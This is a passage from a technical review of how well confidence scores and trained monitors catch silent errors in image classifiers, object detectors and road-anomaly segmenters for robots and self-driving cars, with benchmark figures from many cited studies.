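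Some of the silent failures resembled the mistake involving the nurse in a gown. Malignant lesions from the New York hospital were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, and their features fell among the features of benign lesions.

Bernhardt et al., in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and also found none that consistently beat softmax. Scores that were better at detecting out-of-distribution images were not necessarily better at detecting ordinary mistakes. *OpenMIBOOD*, which tests 24 methods on medical images, reports that findings from large benchmarks of everyday photographs did not apply to medical images. All these studies concern classifiers that label whole images, so their error rates do not apply to driving, where a detector must also find the objects.

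### When small changes to the image reveal an error

Kalita and Singh found that consistency under small changes mostly repeats what softmax confidence already shows. If "curtain" leads "person" by a logit gap of 5, a small change to the image can switch the label to "person" only by lowering the first logit and raising the second by a total of at least 5. In general, a label can change only if

gap ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

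where Δ is the list of changes in the logits and ‖Δ‖ is its length. A gap of 5 therefore needs a movement of at least 3.5. Predictions with large gaps rarely change, whether they are right or wrong, and the original output already contains the gap. Consistency adds information only if right and wrong predictions with the same logits tend to move by different amounts.

Newer confidence scores were hardly better than plain softmax confidence at finding failures on unaltered test images. Kalita and Singh grouped images by logit gap and measured how well the size of the movement separated errors from correct predictions within each group. The AUROC was 0.515, close to chance.

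The consistency score was worse than softmax at finding errors in every group of networks tested. For convolutional networks with pretrained backbones, the average AUROC was 0.876 for softmax, 0.819 for consistency, 0.804 for maximum logit and 0.784 for energy. For transformers, it was 0.891 for softmax and 0.855 for consistency. Calculating consistency also took about 8 to 15 times as long.

Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, the share of copies that kept their label had an AUROC of 0.508, compared with 0.692 for the full consistency score and 0.773 for the plain logit gap. Label changes are therefore least informative for the predictions that robots most need help with.

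A network can also be consistently wrong about a class it has rarely seen. When Kalita and Singh removed 98 per cent of the bird and cat images from a training set, the network recognised only 9 per cent of the birds and cats in the test set, but its label for these images stayed the same under 82 per cent of the small changes. A robot trained on very few images of wheelchairs could mislabel them just as consistently.

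Consistency was more useful when noise had caused the errors. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, it found errors with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the logit gap's. Blurring the image was the most informative change, with an AUROC of 0.878 by itself, compared with 0.753 for the logit gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that depended on the noise is likely to change.

However, engineers need labelled examples of the problem to combine consistency with confidence. The combination raised the AUROC by 0.13 when Kalita and Singh fitted it on the same kind of noise they tested it on. The gain fell to 0.067 when the fitting data included other kinds of noise, and to 0.009 when they fitted it on clean images.

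Attacks that raise confidence in a wrong class were the other exception. For the weakest attack, consistency separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while softmax scored 0.37, worse than chance. An attacker who also tried to keep the label stable could reduce the consistency AUROC to 0.09, but only 6 per cent of those attacks changed the network's answer.

Averaging the network's confidence over altered copies of an image takes less computation than measuring how much its answers differ between them. For networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, averaging over flipped and slightly shifted copies gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary softmax. Most of the experiments used small images, so these gains may not carry over to a robot's camera.

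### Vision-language models

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a caption for each possible class and applying softmax to the similarities. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) found in *ViLU* that other uncertainty methods struggled to beat the highest of these probabilities as a confidence score. This score works well when CLIP is accurate on the task, but can fail on classes that look alike. In one example, CLIP labelled an American Eskimo dog "Siberian husky" with high confidence.

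ViLU is a second network that learns to predict whether CLIP's answer is wrong. It takes CLIP's encodings of the image and the chosen caption, plus a weighted mixture of all the candidate captions' encodings, so it can take similar alternatives into account. Lafon and colleagues report that it consistently improves on the softmax score across 16 datasets.

This result is better than ConfidNet's in the tests by Jaeger and colleagues. This may be because CLIP had not been fitted to the labels in these datasets, so it made more mistakes for the second network to learn from. The method still needs labelled images of the task, and a robot's classifier may later make mistakes unlike those it made on these images.

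*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) addresses changing conditions by updating a statistical description of the encodings as new images arrive. It reports results equal to or better than existing methods, including ViLU, in most tests on ordinary image sets.

Larger models that answer questions about images also make confident mistakes. *VL-Calibration* (2026) sampled 1,000 answers and found that most of the confident errors came from details the model misperceived or that were not in the image. In the rest, the model relied on what is usually true instead of what the image showed. *OODBench* (2026), whose test images include street scenes, found that CLIP and a similar model, BLIP2, could be highly confident that an object did not belong to a category when it did.

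## Can a confidence score reveal an object the detector has missed?

A detector's confidence scores rate only the boxes it outputs, so they cannot reveal an object that has no box. Other values inside the detector carry some information about missed objects, and monitors that use them can flag frames where a miss is likely. In tests so far, these monitors have either raised many false alarms or helped much less when conditions changed.

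### Where an object can disappear

Detectors build their list of boxes in several steps, and an object can be lost at any of them. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traced missed objects through two common detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet.

Both detectors first cover the image with a dense grid of boxes of different shapes and sizes. Faster R-CNN then gives each box an "objectness" score, which estimates how likely it is to contain any object, and keeps the best 1,000 for an image of 640 by 480 pixels. RetinaNet skips this selection and keeps all 163,206 boxes. If none of the remaining boxes fits the nurse in the corridor, the later steps cannot detect her.

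Next, one part of the network shifts and resizes each candidate box to fit the object more closely. A bad adjustment can move the box off the nurse. Another part scores each candidate for every known class and for "background", meaning anything the detector should ignore. The detector then deletes every candidate whose scores for the known classes are all below a cut-off, which Miller and colleagues set at 0.3. If the best candidate for the nurse scores 0.2 for "person" and 0.75 for "background", the detector deletes all her candidates at this step and leaves her out of its output.

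Several candidate boxes usually cover the same object, so the last step removes duplicates. Within each class, it keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily. It can therefore keep a badly placed box that scores 0.8 and delete a well-placed one that scores 0.7.

Faster R-CNN missed 29 per cent of the objects in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and RetinaNet missed 33 per cent. An object counted as missed if no reported box had the right class and overlapped it well enough. The table shows where the missed objects were lost.

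| What went wrong | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| No candidate box fitted the object | 20.0% | 5.9% |
| The adjustment moved the box off the object | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| The classifier scored the object as background | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| The classifier gave the object another class | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| A worse box deleted the right one | 7.1% | 6.6% |

So in most cases a candidate box did fit the object, but the classifier treated its contents as background. This error was even more common for robots searching tunnels and caves for items such as backpacks and survivors, causing 83 per cent of Faster R-CNN's misses and 95 per cent of RetinaNet's. When a person held up objects at odd angles in front of a humanoid robot, most misses instead occurred because the detector confused the object with another class. Miller and colleagues warn that a fix developed on benchmark photographs may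 therefore help a robot much less.

How a detector misses an object also depends on the kind of object. Miller, Goode and colleagues (2022), in *Why Object Detectors Fail*, ran the same two detectors on five image collections and found that small objects were left without a candidate box more often than other objects. The detectors were especially likely to classify camouflaged animals as background. Both studies cover detectors that start from a grid of boxes, so the shares may differ for newer designs such as DETR.

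### What is left to score

Miller and colleagues sorted the COCO misses by what the detector reported. About half had no related box (47 per cent for Faster R-CNN and 52 per cent for RetinaNet), which leaves a monitor no score to check. Most of the others had a badly fitting box nearby. A monitor can check the confidence of such a box, but the score may well be high.

The detector did compute a score of 0.2 for the nurse, but it deleted the box before the planner or the monitor could use it. Lowering the cut-off can recover a missed object only if a fitting candidate reached the classifier and was rejected because of its class score. On COCO, that means it could recover at most about 70 per cent of Faster R-CNN's misses and 87 per cent of RetinaNet's. The real gain would be smaller, because some of those objects may have had scores close to zero.

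Lowering the score threshold to recover missed objects also admits more false ones. If scores are perfectly calibrated, only one in ten boxes that score 0.1 contains the object it names, so each real object recovered at that score comes with nine false ones on average. A robot that brakes for all of them will stop too often to make much progress.

Miller and colleagues suggest using the objectness score as a warning instead, because a region with high objectness but no reported box might contain a missed object. They note that Faster R-CNN's first stage had proposed a region for every object that its classifier later scored as background. This is partly true by definition, since they count objects without a fitting candidate in a different row of the table. They did not measure how many empty regions also get high objectness, which would determine the number of false alarms.

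### Looking for misses in whole frames

Yatbaz and colleagues tested whether a monitor could at least identify which frames contain a miss. They ran CenterPoint, which detects road users in laser scans, on nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes. They considered only objects in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the vehicle. Even with a score cut-off as low as 0.1, CenterPoint missed at least one of these objects in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, or 15 per cent.

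The TRIM monitor uses activations, the numbers that the detector's intermediate layers produce. Each layer has many channels, and each channel is a map of how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the scene. For every channel, TRIM records the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version used 384 channels from two of the earlier layers, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network took these numbers for four consecutive frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimated the probability that the detector had missed an object in the latest one. It was trained on 22,507 other frames, 3,040 of which contained a miss.

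| What the monitor used | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score in the frame | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| The same score averaged over four frames | 0.423 | 95.9% |
| Distance from the activations of frames without a miss | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Activations from one frame, with training | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Activations from four frames, with training | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Yatbaz and colleagues suspect that flagging frames with a low top score does worse than chance because frames with a missed object tend to be busier. For example, an almost empty road with one distant car might have a top score of 0.7, while a busy junction with fifteen road users has a top score of 0.95 even though the detector has missed a cyclist. Reversing the rule to flag frames with a high top score would give an AUROC of 0.564, but the monitor would then mostly be detecting busy traffic rather than missed objects.

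TRIM's best version was clearly better than chance, but it would be hard to use in driving. To catch 80 per cent of the frames in which the detector missed an object, it had to flag 50 per cent of the frames without a miss. In this test set, that means about 730 correct alarms and 2,560 false ones, so 22 per cent of the alarms were correct, compared with 15 per cent for alarms raised at random. To catch 95 per cent of the frames with a miss, it had to flag 76 per cent of those without one. To catch 99 per cent, every version tested had to flag more than 90 per cent.

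Yatbaz and colleagues tested one detector on one dataset. They call the study preliminary and recommend TRIM as a supplement to other evidence. The alarm applies to the whole frame and does not identify which object is missing or where it is. The result also depends on how they define a miss, since the AUROC rose when they required boxes to be closer to the true object.

The comparison with confidence is also limited, because the baseline uses only the highest score in the frame and ignores the number of boxes and all the other scores. The failure of this one simple rule does not show that confidence scores contain no information about misses.

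### Confidence scores with a trained monitor

Keser and Knoll (2026) tested confidence more fairly in *LFA*. They used camera images from KITTI and from BDD100K, a larger driving dataset with more varied weather and lighting. As in the TRIM study, the monitors had to detect whether the detector had missed anything in the frame. But here the confidence monitor was a classifier that took the detector's output scores as input, and Keser and Knoll trained it the same way as the monitors that used activations.

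The table gives the AUROC for three monitors. One used confidence scores, another used activations from the backbone's last layer, and the third, LFA (Layer Feature Attention), combined activations from four layers and learned how much weight to give each.

| Detector and dataset | Confidence scores | Last layer | LFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | 0.891 | 0.912 |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | 0.793 | 0.842 |
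| DETR, BDD100K | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.716 |

LFA ranked first in every comparison, but on BDD100K it beat confidence scores by only 0.007 and 0.016. Confidence scores even beat the last layer's activations there. So the scores on the boxes a detector reports can help show that it has missed another object in the same frame.

It is less clear how a trained monitor can use these scores to predict missed objects. It may learn that a frame with many low scores is crowded, dark or full of distant objects, and that detectors often miss something in such frames. If so, it recognises difficult scenes, not the missed objects themselves. It would help least when the detector misses a lone pedestrian on an otherwise easy stretch of road, where every reported box has a high score.

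The two studies don't show how much of the gap between 0.436 and these figures comes from training, because they used different sensors, detectors and definitions of a miss, and TRIM covered only the forward corridor. The most useful layers also varied, so an engineering team would probably have to choose them for its own detector and surroundings. TRIM did best with early and middle layers, while LFA gave most weight to a fairly early layer on KITTI and a deeper one on BDD100K.

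### Comparing the detector with another network

Some monitors use a second network that may have registered objects the detector missed. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compares the internal features of a YOLOv8 detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose backbone trained without labels. The monitor turns each set of features into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. During training, it learns to make the angle small for images where the detector found every person and large for images where the detector missed someone.

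On COCO photographs, the monitor separated these two kinds of image with an AUROC of 0.929. Three methods that look for unfamiliar features in the detector scored between 0.525 and 0.543, barely above chance. Their low scores make sense because a detector can easily miss a half-hidden person in an ordinary photograph.

Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would reject about 5 per cent of the images in which the detector had missed no one. The detector found 64.3 per cent of the people across all the images and 84.5 per cent of those in the images the monitor accepted. The second figure is higher because it leaves out the people in rejected images, not because the detector improved. But a robot that slowed down for every rejected image would encounter far fewer undetected people at full speed.

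Much of this benefit disappeared under a distribution shift. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same threshold and tested the monitor on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and photographs of bad weather. The detector found an average of 34.2 per cent of the people in accepted images, compared with 29.1 per cent without a monitor. In the bad-weather photographs, the closest to a robot's work, the share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that the monitor achieves 85 per cent on new kinds of image too, but their results do not support that.

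The method's gain seems to come from combining the two networks and training on examples of misses, and probably not from the angle. An ordinary classifier trained on the same combined features reached 83.7 per cent on COCO, close to the method's 84.5 per cent, while a classifier that used only DINO features reached 69.1 per cent. Zimmermann and colleagues did not compare the method with a monitor trained on confidence scores, which did well in Keser and Knoll's tests, so its advantage over confidence is unknown. Running DINO alongside the detector also takes considerable extra computation.

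### Predicting which object is missing

An alarm for a whole frame can prompt a vehicle to slow down, but it doesn't indicate where to steer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, trained a separate network to draw boxes around the objects that a given detector would miss. The network needs only the camera image and, for training, a record of the detector's past misses, so it works without access to the detector's internal layers.

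On KITTI, the predictor found 88 per cent of the missed objects, and 82 per cent of the boxes it drew were correct. These figures are far better than TRIM's but not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues built their dataset from images that contained at least one missed object. In ordinary driving, many frames contain none, and every box the predictor draws in those frames is a false alarm.

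The network that predicts missed objects learned its own cues because hand-written rules left too much out. More than 28 per cent of the missed objects matched none of the usual explanations, such as being small or partly hidden. Different detectors also tended to miss different objects, so engineers would have to train a new predictor for each detector.

This monitor is in effect a second detector that specialises in the first one's mistakes, and it can miss objects too. Yang and colleagues point out a similar limit in an earlier method, which compares detections from successive frames or from two cameras and looks for objects detected in only one of the two images. If the detector misses the nurse in both images, the method finds no difference.

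### Treating low confidence as the sign of an unknown object

Some driving systems use low confidence to decide when they need help. In SIGMA, a design by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, a fast detector runs on the vehicle and a larger model in the cloud can identify objects that the detector does not know. A box with confidence below a threshold c counts as a possible unknown object. Chen and colleagues choose the c that maximises

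G(c) = share of unknown objects scoring below c + share of known objects scoring above c

The detector was trained on 38 kinds of object in a driving simulator, with a confidence threshold of 0.8. On test images with six kinds of object absent from its training data, 61 per cent of the unknown objects scored below the threshold, and 89 per cent of the known ones scored above it. The other 39 per cent of unknown objects passed as known ones and triggered no request for help.

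Even the 61 per cent figure excludes missed objects, because G counts only objects that have a box. Chen and colleagues also removed hidden and partly visible objects from their images, and those are among the most likely to be missed. A known object with a confident but wrong label also passes the test.

Before it contacts the cloud, SIGMA also simulates several versions of the scene to check whether better information would improve the planned route. It creates these versions by shifting the obstacles that the detector has already found. None of them contains an extra pedestrian, so a pedestrian the detector missed cannot prompt a request.

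The design does help with objects that have low-confidence boxes. The vehicle already treats them as obstacles and steers well clear, and the cloud model can help it choose a better route. On a simulated route with four unknown objects, this cut travel time from 25.9 to 22.4 seconds. That gain in efficiency is little evidence about safety around objects the detector misses.

Uncertainty can reveal a missed object when a network scores every location, not just the boxes it reports. A segmenter does this, although it may confidently label an unknown obstacle as road. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a segmenter that maps the area around a simulated car from above. They placed animals on the road. The segmenter's training data had contained no such animals, and it never identified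 them. When its epistemic uncertainty passed a threshold, hand-written rules checked what the surrounding traffic was doing. If several vehicles changed lanes at the same place with no junction to explain it, the rules inferred an obstacle.

Rules triggered by an uncertainty estimate recovered the animal in 29 per cent of the relevant frames in one simulated town and 33 per cent in another, with no false alarms. Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the remaining misses to the estimate, which did not trigger the rules every time an animal was there. The rules also rely on observing traffic, so they could not have found an animal on a road with no other vehicles.

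## How well do confidence scores find unknown obstacles on the road?

If a segmenter labels an unknown obstacle such as a mattress as "road", its confidence there might still be low enough to raise an alarm. In a widely used public benchmark, the softmax confidence of an ordinary network revealed about a third of the obstacles and raised several false alarms per image. The share of obstacles found roughly doubled when researchers retrained the network to give low confidence on pictures of unrelated objects.

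Every method in these benchmarks gives each pixel an anomaly score, which should be high on unknown objects and low elsewhere. For softmax confidence, this score is one minus the maximum softmax probability. Most methods start from a segmenter trained on the 19 classes of Cityscapes, so an "unknown" object is one that fits none of those classes.

### Pasted objects and real ones

LostAndFound, released in 2016, shows real obstacles on German streets, filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. It has 1,203 test images but only nine kinds of obstacle in 13 places, and many of the images are neighbouring video frames. It also counts children and bicycles as unknown, although Cityscapes contains both. Later studies often use a filtered version without them, which has 1,043 images and 1,709 obstacles.

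Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, pasted objects such as sofas, cows and aeroplanes into Cityscapes images. Many test images can be made easily this way, but a method can score well by detecting traces of the pasting. The benchmark's Fishyscapes Web section uses new objects from the internet every three months. Between March and June 2019, the researchers also made the pasting more realistic, for example by adding motion blur. The best method on the March images, which detected unusual features inside the network, fell from 78.9 to 41.9 out of 100. Softmax confidence scored about 18 both times, so the June images were probably not harder in general.

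*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real photographs. Its anomaly track, RoadAnomaly21, contains street scenes from the web with animals, unusual vehicles and other objects anywhere in the picture. For the obstacle track, RoadObstacle21, the researchers put objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Switzerland and Germany. Scoring in this track covers only the road.

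| Test set | Unknown objects | Images | Kinds of object | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound | Real | 1,203 | 9 | Public |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted | 1,000 | 12 | Hidden |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Real | 275 | 7 | Hidden |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Real | 100 | 26 | Hidden |
| RoadObstacle21 | Real | 327 | 31 | Hidden |

Hiding the test labels matters because a developer who has them can train a network to recognise the particular objects in the test. Blum and colleagues point out that this network's results would look the same as those of a method that recognises anything unfamiliar.

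### Counting pixels and counting obstacles

The usual pixel score is average precision. At any threshold on the anomaly score,

precision = flagged obstacle pixels / all flagged pixels

recall = flagged obstacle pixels / all obstacle pixels

Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it is 100 per cent for a perfect method. For random guessing, it equals the share of pixels that belong to obstacles.

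Average precision accounts for how rare obstacles are, unlike the false alarm rate at 95 per cent recall (FPR95). RoadObstacle21 has about 326 road pixels for every obstacle pixel. Softmax confidence has an FPR95 of 16.6 per cent there, so for every 950 obstacle pixels it detects, it also flags about 54,000 road pixels. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged pixels are on an obstacle.

Average precision is also hard to compare between datasets, because it depends on how rare the obstacles are. Softmax confidence scored 12.9 per cent on the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static and only 1.8 per cent on the real ones of Fishyscapes Lost & Found. Random guessing would have scored 2.5 per cent on Static and 0.3 per cent on Lost & Found, so softmax scored five or six times higher than guessing on both.

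A method can also get a high pixel score while missing most of the small obstacles. Suppose a road has one fallen wardrobe that covers 10,000 pixels and nine bricks that cover 100 pixels each. A method that flags only the wardrobe has found 92 per cent of the obstacle pixels but only one of the ten obstacles. In RoadObstacle21, obstacles range from 18 to 77,435 pixels, so the largest has the same weight in a pixel score as about 4,300 of the smallest.

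Chan and colleagues therefore also count components, which are connected groups of obstacle pixels. For each one, they measure the overlap with all the flagged regions that touch it:

overlap = pixels in both / pixels in either

The overlap is the number of pixels shared by the obstacle and the flagged region, divided by the number in either one, excluding flagged pixels that correctly cover another obstacle. An obstacle counts as found if the overlap exceeds a threshold, which is 0.25 at its loosest. Suppose a flagged region of 600 pixels covers 300 pixels of a 400-pixel obstacle and no other obstacle. The overlap is 300/700, or 0.43, so the obstacle counts as found at a threshold of 0.25 and as missed at 0.5. A flagged region counts as false if the fraction of its pixels that lie on an obstacle does not exceed the same threshold.

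Counting regions requires a cut-off on the anomaly score. By default, the benchmark uses the cut-off that gives each method its best balance of pixel precision and recall on the test images and, in the obstacle track, then discards flagged regions smaller than 50 pixels. The counts are optimistic because a vehicle's engineers would have to choose a cut-off without the correct labels for the images it will encounter.

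### What the methods found in 2021

The table gives the results on RoadObstacle21, which contains 388 obstacles, at the loosest matching threshold.

| Anomaly score | Obstacles found | False regions | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 133 (34%) | 1,494 | 15.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 37 (10%) | 2,782 | 3.7% |
| Ensemble | 53 (14%) | 3,758 | 1.1% |
| Entropy after training with auxiliary images | 252 (65%) | 151 | 85.1% |

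Softmax confidence produced between four and five false regions per image and still missed two-thirds of the obstacles. Its component F1, a score out of 100 that is lowered by both missed obstacles and false regions, was 6.9 at the default cut-off and would have been about 11 at a better one. The network trained with auxiliary images scored 54.2 at the default cut-off.

The table does not show that dropout and ensembles are worse than plain softmax. According to the appendix to Chan and colleagues' paper, the softmax and auxiliary-image entries used the same network design, with a WideResNet38 backbone, while dropout used an older backbone, Xception. On ordinary Cityscapes images, the older network's segmentation accuracy was 80.3 per cent, compared with 90.3 per cent for the newer one. The paper does not specify which network the ensemble used. The dropout and ensemble entries also used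 only the disagreement between predictions as their anomaly score, which Xia and Bouganis found to be a weaker signal than total entropy.

Dropout did better on more familiar roads. On the filtered LostAndFound set, the same dropout entry found 29 per cent of the obstacles and softmax found 27 per cent, though dropout raised nearly three times as many false regions. Blum and colleagues applied both methods to the same type of network, and on Fishyscapes Lost & Found dropout's disagreement had an average precision of 9.8 per cent, against 1.8 per cent for softmax. Dropout's poor result on RoadObstacle21 may come from the weaker network, the unfamiliar road surfaces or both.

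Methods that do not rely on confidence did well too. Road inpainting erases patches of road, fills them in from their surroundings and compares the result with the original picture. An obstacle disappears in the filled-in version, so the two pictures differ. This method found 309 obstacles (80 per cent), more than any other, and produced 580 false regions. It requires the location of the road as an input.

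### What the auxiliary images changed

The comparison between softmax and the network trained with auxiliary images is fairer, because the design is the same. Researchers took the trained segmenter and briefly continued its training with a mixture of Cityscapes street scenes and COCO photographs that contain no Cityscapes classes. On street scenes, the loss was the usual cross-entropy. On the auxiliary photographs, it was the average over all K classes of the negative log probability:

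auxiliary loss = −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k

This loss is lowest when every class has the same probability. With 19 classes, the auxiliary loss is about 6.4 for a pixel that the network labels "road" with a probability of 0.98, if the other classes share the rest equally. The loss is 2.9 if all 19 classes are equally likely. The entropy of the prediction is 0.16 nats in the first case and 2.94 nats in the second, so a threshold on entropy can separate them.

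Entropy is a confidence measure, computed from the same softmax probabilities as the baseline. The main change was in the training. The auxiliary loss directly penalises the network for high confidence on an object outside its list of classes, which ordinary training never does.

A later experiment supports this explanation. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, built a segmenter on the pretrained DINOv2 backbone and tested softmax entropy with and without auxiliary training on COCO. The auxiliary training raised average precision from 42.7 to 81.5 per cent on RoadObstacle21 and from 36.9 to 85.4 per cent on LostAndFound, where it also lowered FPR95 from 14.9 to 1.2 per cent.

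The low number of false regions in 2021 may be partly due to a second step that removes regions likely to be false. According to Shoeb and colleagues, the benchmark entry used this step. They left it out of their own test, where an average of 36 per cent of each flagged region lay on an obstacle, compared with 63 per cent for the benchmark entry.

Auxiliary training also lowered the DINOv2 segmenter's accuracy on known classes by about two percentage points. A vehicle encounters pedestrians and cars far more often than unknown obstacles such as mattresses, so even a small loss on known classes could outweigh the gain.

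### Do the images teach only some kinds of unknown?

A network trained to be uncertain about COCO photographs may have learned to recognise the kinds of object in COCO and little else. Shoeb and colleagues raise this risk and ask whether an object is still out-of-distribution once a network has trained on similar ones. For example, COCO includes teddy bears, and the obstacles in RoadObstacle21 include stuffed toys.

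An early experiment shows how much the choice of auxiliary data matters. Blum and colleagues trained a segmenter to have high entropy on the parts of Cityscapes images that belong to no evaluated class, such as bridges and the backs of street signs. This raised the average precision of entropy on pasted objects from 15.4 to 27.5 per cent. The real obstacles in Fishyscapes Lost & Found, such as lost cargo, have little in common with those training regions, and on them average precision fell from 2.9 to 1.7 per cent, although FPR95 improved.

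The gains from COCO also varied with the kind of object. In RoadAnomaly21, auxiliary training raised average precision from 25 to 92 per cent on images with only animals and from 30 to 79 per cent on those with only vehicles. On other objects, such as cones and tents, it rose from 26 to 52 per cent. This pattern fits the objection, since COCO contains many animals. But the last group has only 11 images, and its score still doubled, so the network had learned something that extends beyond animals.

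Some recent methods do well without auxiliary images. RbA, for example, has an average precision of 87.9 per cent on RoadObstacle21 without them and 95.1 per cent with them. Its FPR95 improves proportionally more, from 3.3 to 0.08 per cent. Auxiliary images therefore seem to help most with the last few obstacle pixels, which the network would otherwise confidently label as road.

A stricter test would remove one kind of object from the auxiliary images and then measure how well the network finds that kind on the road. Shoeb and colleagues note that different methods use different collections of images, and that little research has examined how this choice affects the result.

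### Networks that can reject every class

RbA, short for "rejected by all", lets every known class have a low score at the same pixel, which softmax does not allow. It uses Mask2Former, a segmenter that divides the task in two. Mask2Former predicts a set of masks, each marking a region of the image, and a separate list of class probabilities for each mask. The score of class k at a pixel is

q_k = Σ_i p_i(k) · m_i

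where p_i(k) is the probability that mask i shows class k, and m_i is how strongly that mask covers the pixel. The anomaly score is

RbA = −Σ_k tanh(q_k)

where tanh is a function that limits the contribution of each class to at most 1. If a road mask with a class probability of 0.98 covers a pixel with a strength of 0.99, then q is 0.97 and the anomaly score is −0.75. If the same mask covers the pixel with a strength of only 0.1 and no other mask covers it, the anomaly score is −0.10. But if the road mask covers the obstacle as strongly as it covers the road, the obstacle gets the same score as the road and the failure is silent.

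The table compares recent methods on RoadObstacle21, using figures from Shoeb and colleagues.

| Method | Auxiliary images | Average precision | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | Yes | 95.1% | 57.4 |
| UEM | Yes | 94.4% | 43.3 |
| UNO | Yes | 93.2% | 77.7 |
| LR | Yes | 92.0% | 78.4 |
| PixOOD | No | 88.9% | 50.8 |
| RbA | No | 87.9% | 50.4 |

The pixel and obstacle rankings differ a lot. UEM ranks second on pixels but last on obstacles, probably because it breaks obstacles into fragments or flags many small false regions. UNO also builds on Mask2Former and adds an output trained to mark unknown objects.

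Several of the others use foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge collections of images for general use. UEM and PixOOD use features from one such model, DINOv2. UEM compares how likely a pixel's features are among auxiliary objects with how likely they are among known classes. It does this in a separate module, so the segmenter keeps its accuracy. PixOOD models only how the features of each known class vary. Neither shows that a network can recognise something it has never encountered, because the pretraining images may well have included similar objects.

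LR uses features from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a foundation model that outlines whatever object a user points to. SAM works with whole segments instead of separate pixels, which may explain why LR does best on components. But an object gets no mask unless SAM receives a prompt at its location. On LostAndFound, LR had the highest component F1 in the review, 72.6, but its FPR95 was 100 per cent, meaning it would have to flag the entire road to catch 95 per cent of the obstacle pixels. One likely reason is that some obstacles never received a mask, which would make them equivalent to objects that a detector misses.

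*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) adds evidence from outside the segmenter's class probabilities. It turns the confidence of SAM 2, a newer version of SAM, into an anomaly score. It then checks each flagged region against a depth map estimated from the same camera image, to separate real obstacles, which stand above the road, from stains and shadows, which lie flat on it. The paper reports results on five datasets that match or exceed those of methods with special training. The depth check can also fail, as when van Dijk and de Croon's depth network showed flat road where they had pasted a fridge.

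In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, He, Tang and colleagues (2026) align Mask2Former's features with CLIP's encodings of known class names, aiming to reduce false alarms on background objects that look odd but belong to a known class. They combine similarity to those names with ordinary confidence and report the best results so far on RoadAnomaly, SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes.

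Some papers compare new methods on very few images. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares methods on SegmentMeIfYouCan's validation sets, whose labels are public. These sets contain only 10 images for the anomaly track and 30 for the obstacle track, and Chan and colleagues warn that they do not represent the test data.

These methods are also hard to use in a vehicle because they are slow. The 2021 entropy method took 1.07 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and Monte Carlo dropout took 19.7 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 15 metres in 1.07 seconds. RbA and UNO use a backbone with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

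### Finding whole objects

Shoeb and colleagues describe the existing benchmarks as saturated, and an average precision of 95 per cent leaves little room for improvement. Results are much worse when a method has to outline each object separately. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) relabelled 787 test images from Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan to test this. In RoadAnomaly21, where a flock of sheep had counted as one region, the number of targets rose from 262 to 739.

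OoDIS also reports average precision, but for objects instead of pixels. A predicted object counts as correct if its outline overlaps the true one by at least a set amount. The table sets this at 50 per cent and gives results for all objects and for three size ranges.

| Method | All objects | Under 1,000 pixels | 1,000 to 10,000 pixels | Over 10,000 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 42.8% | 19.9% | 55.3% | 31.7% |
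| Mask2Anomaly | 24.3% | 2.7% | 53.2% | 48.3% |
| U3HS | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

U3HS, the only method without auxiliary images, often spotted the objects but could not outline them accurately. UGainS uses RbA to find uncertain areas, then prompts SAM with points inside them. If RbA scores an obstacle as ordinary road, SAM gets no prompt to outline it. UGainS also produced many false objects.

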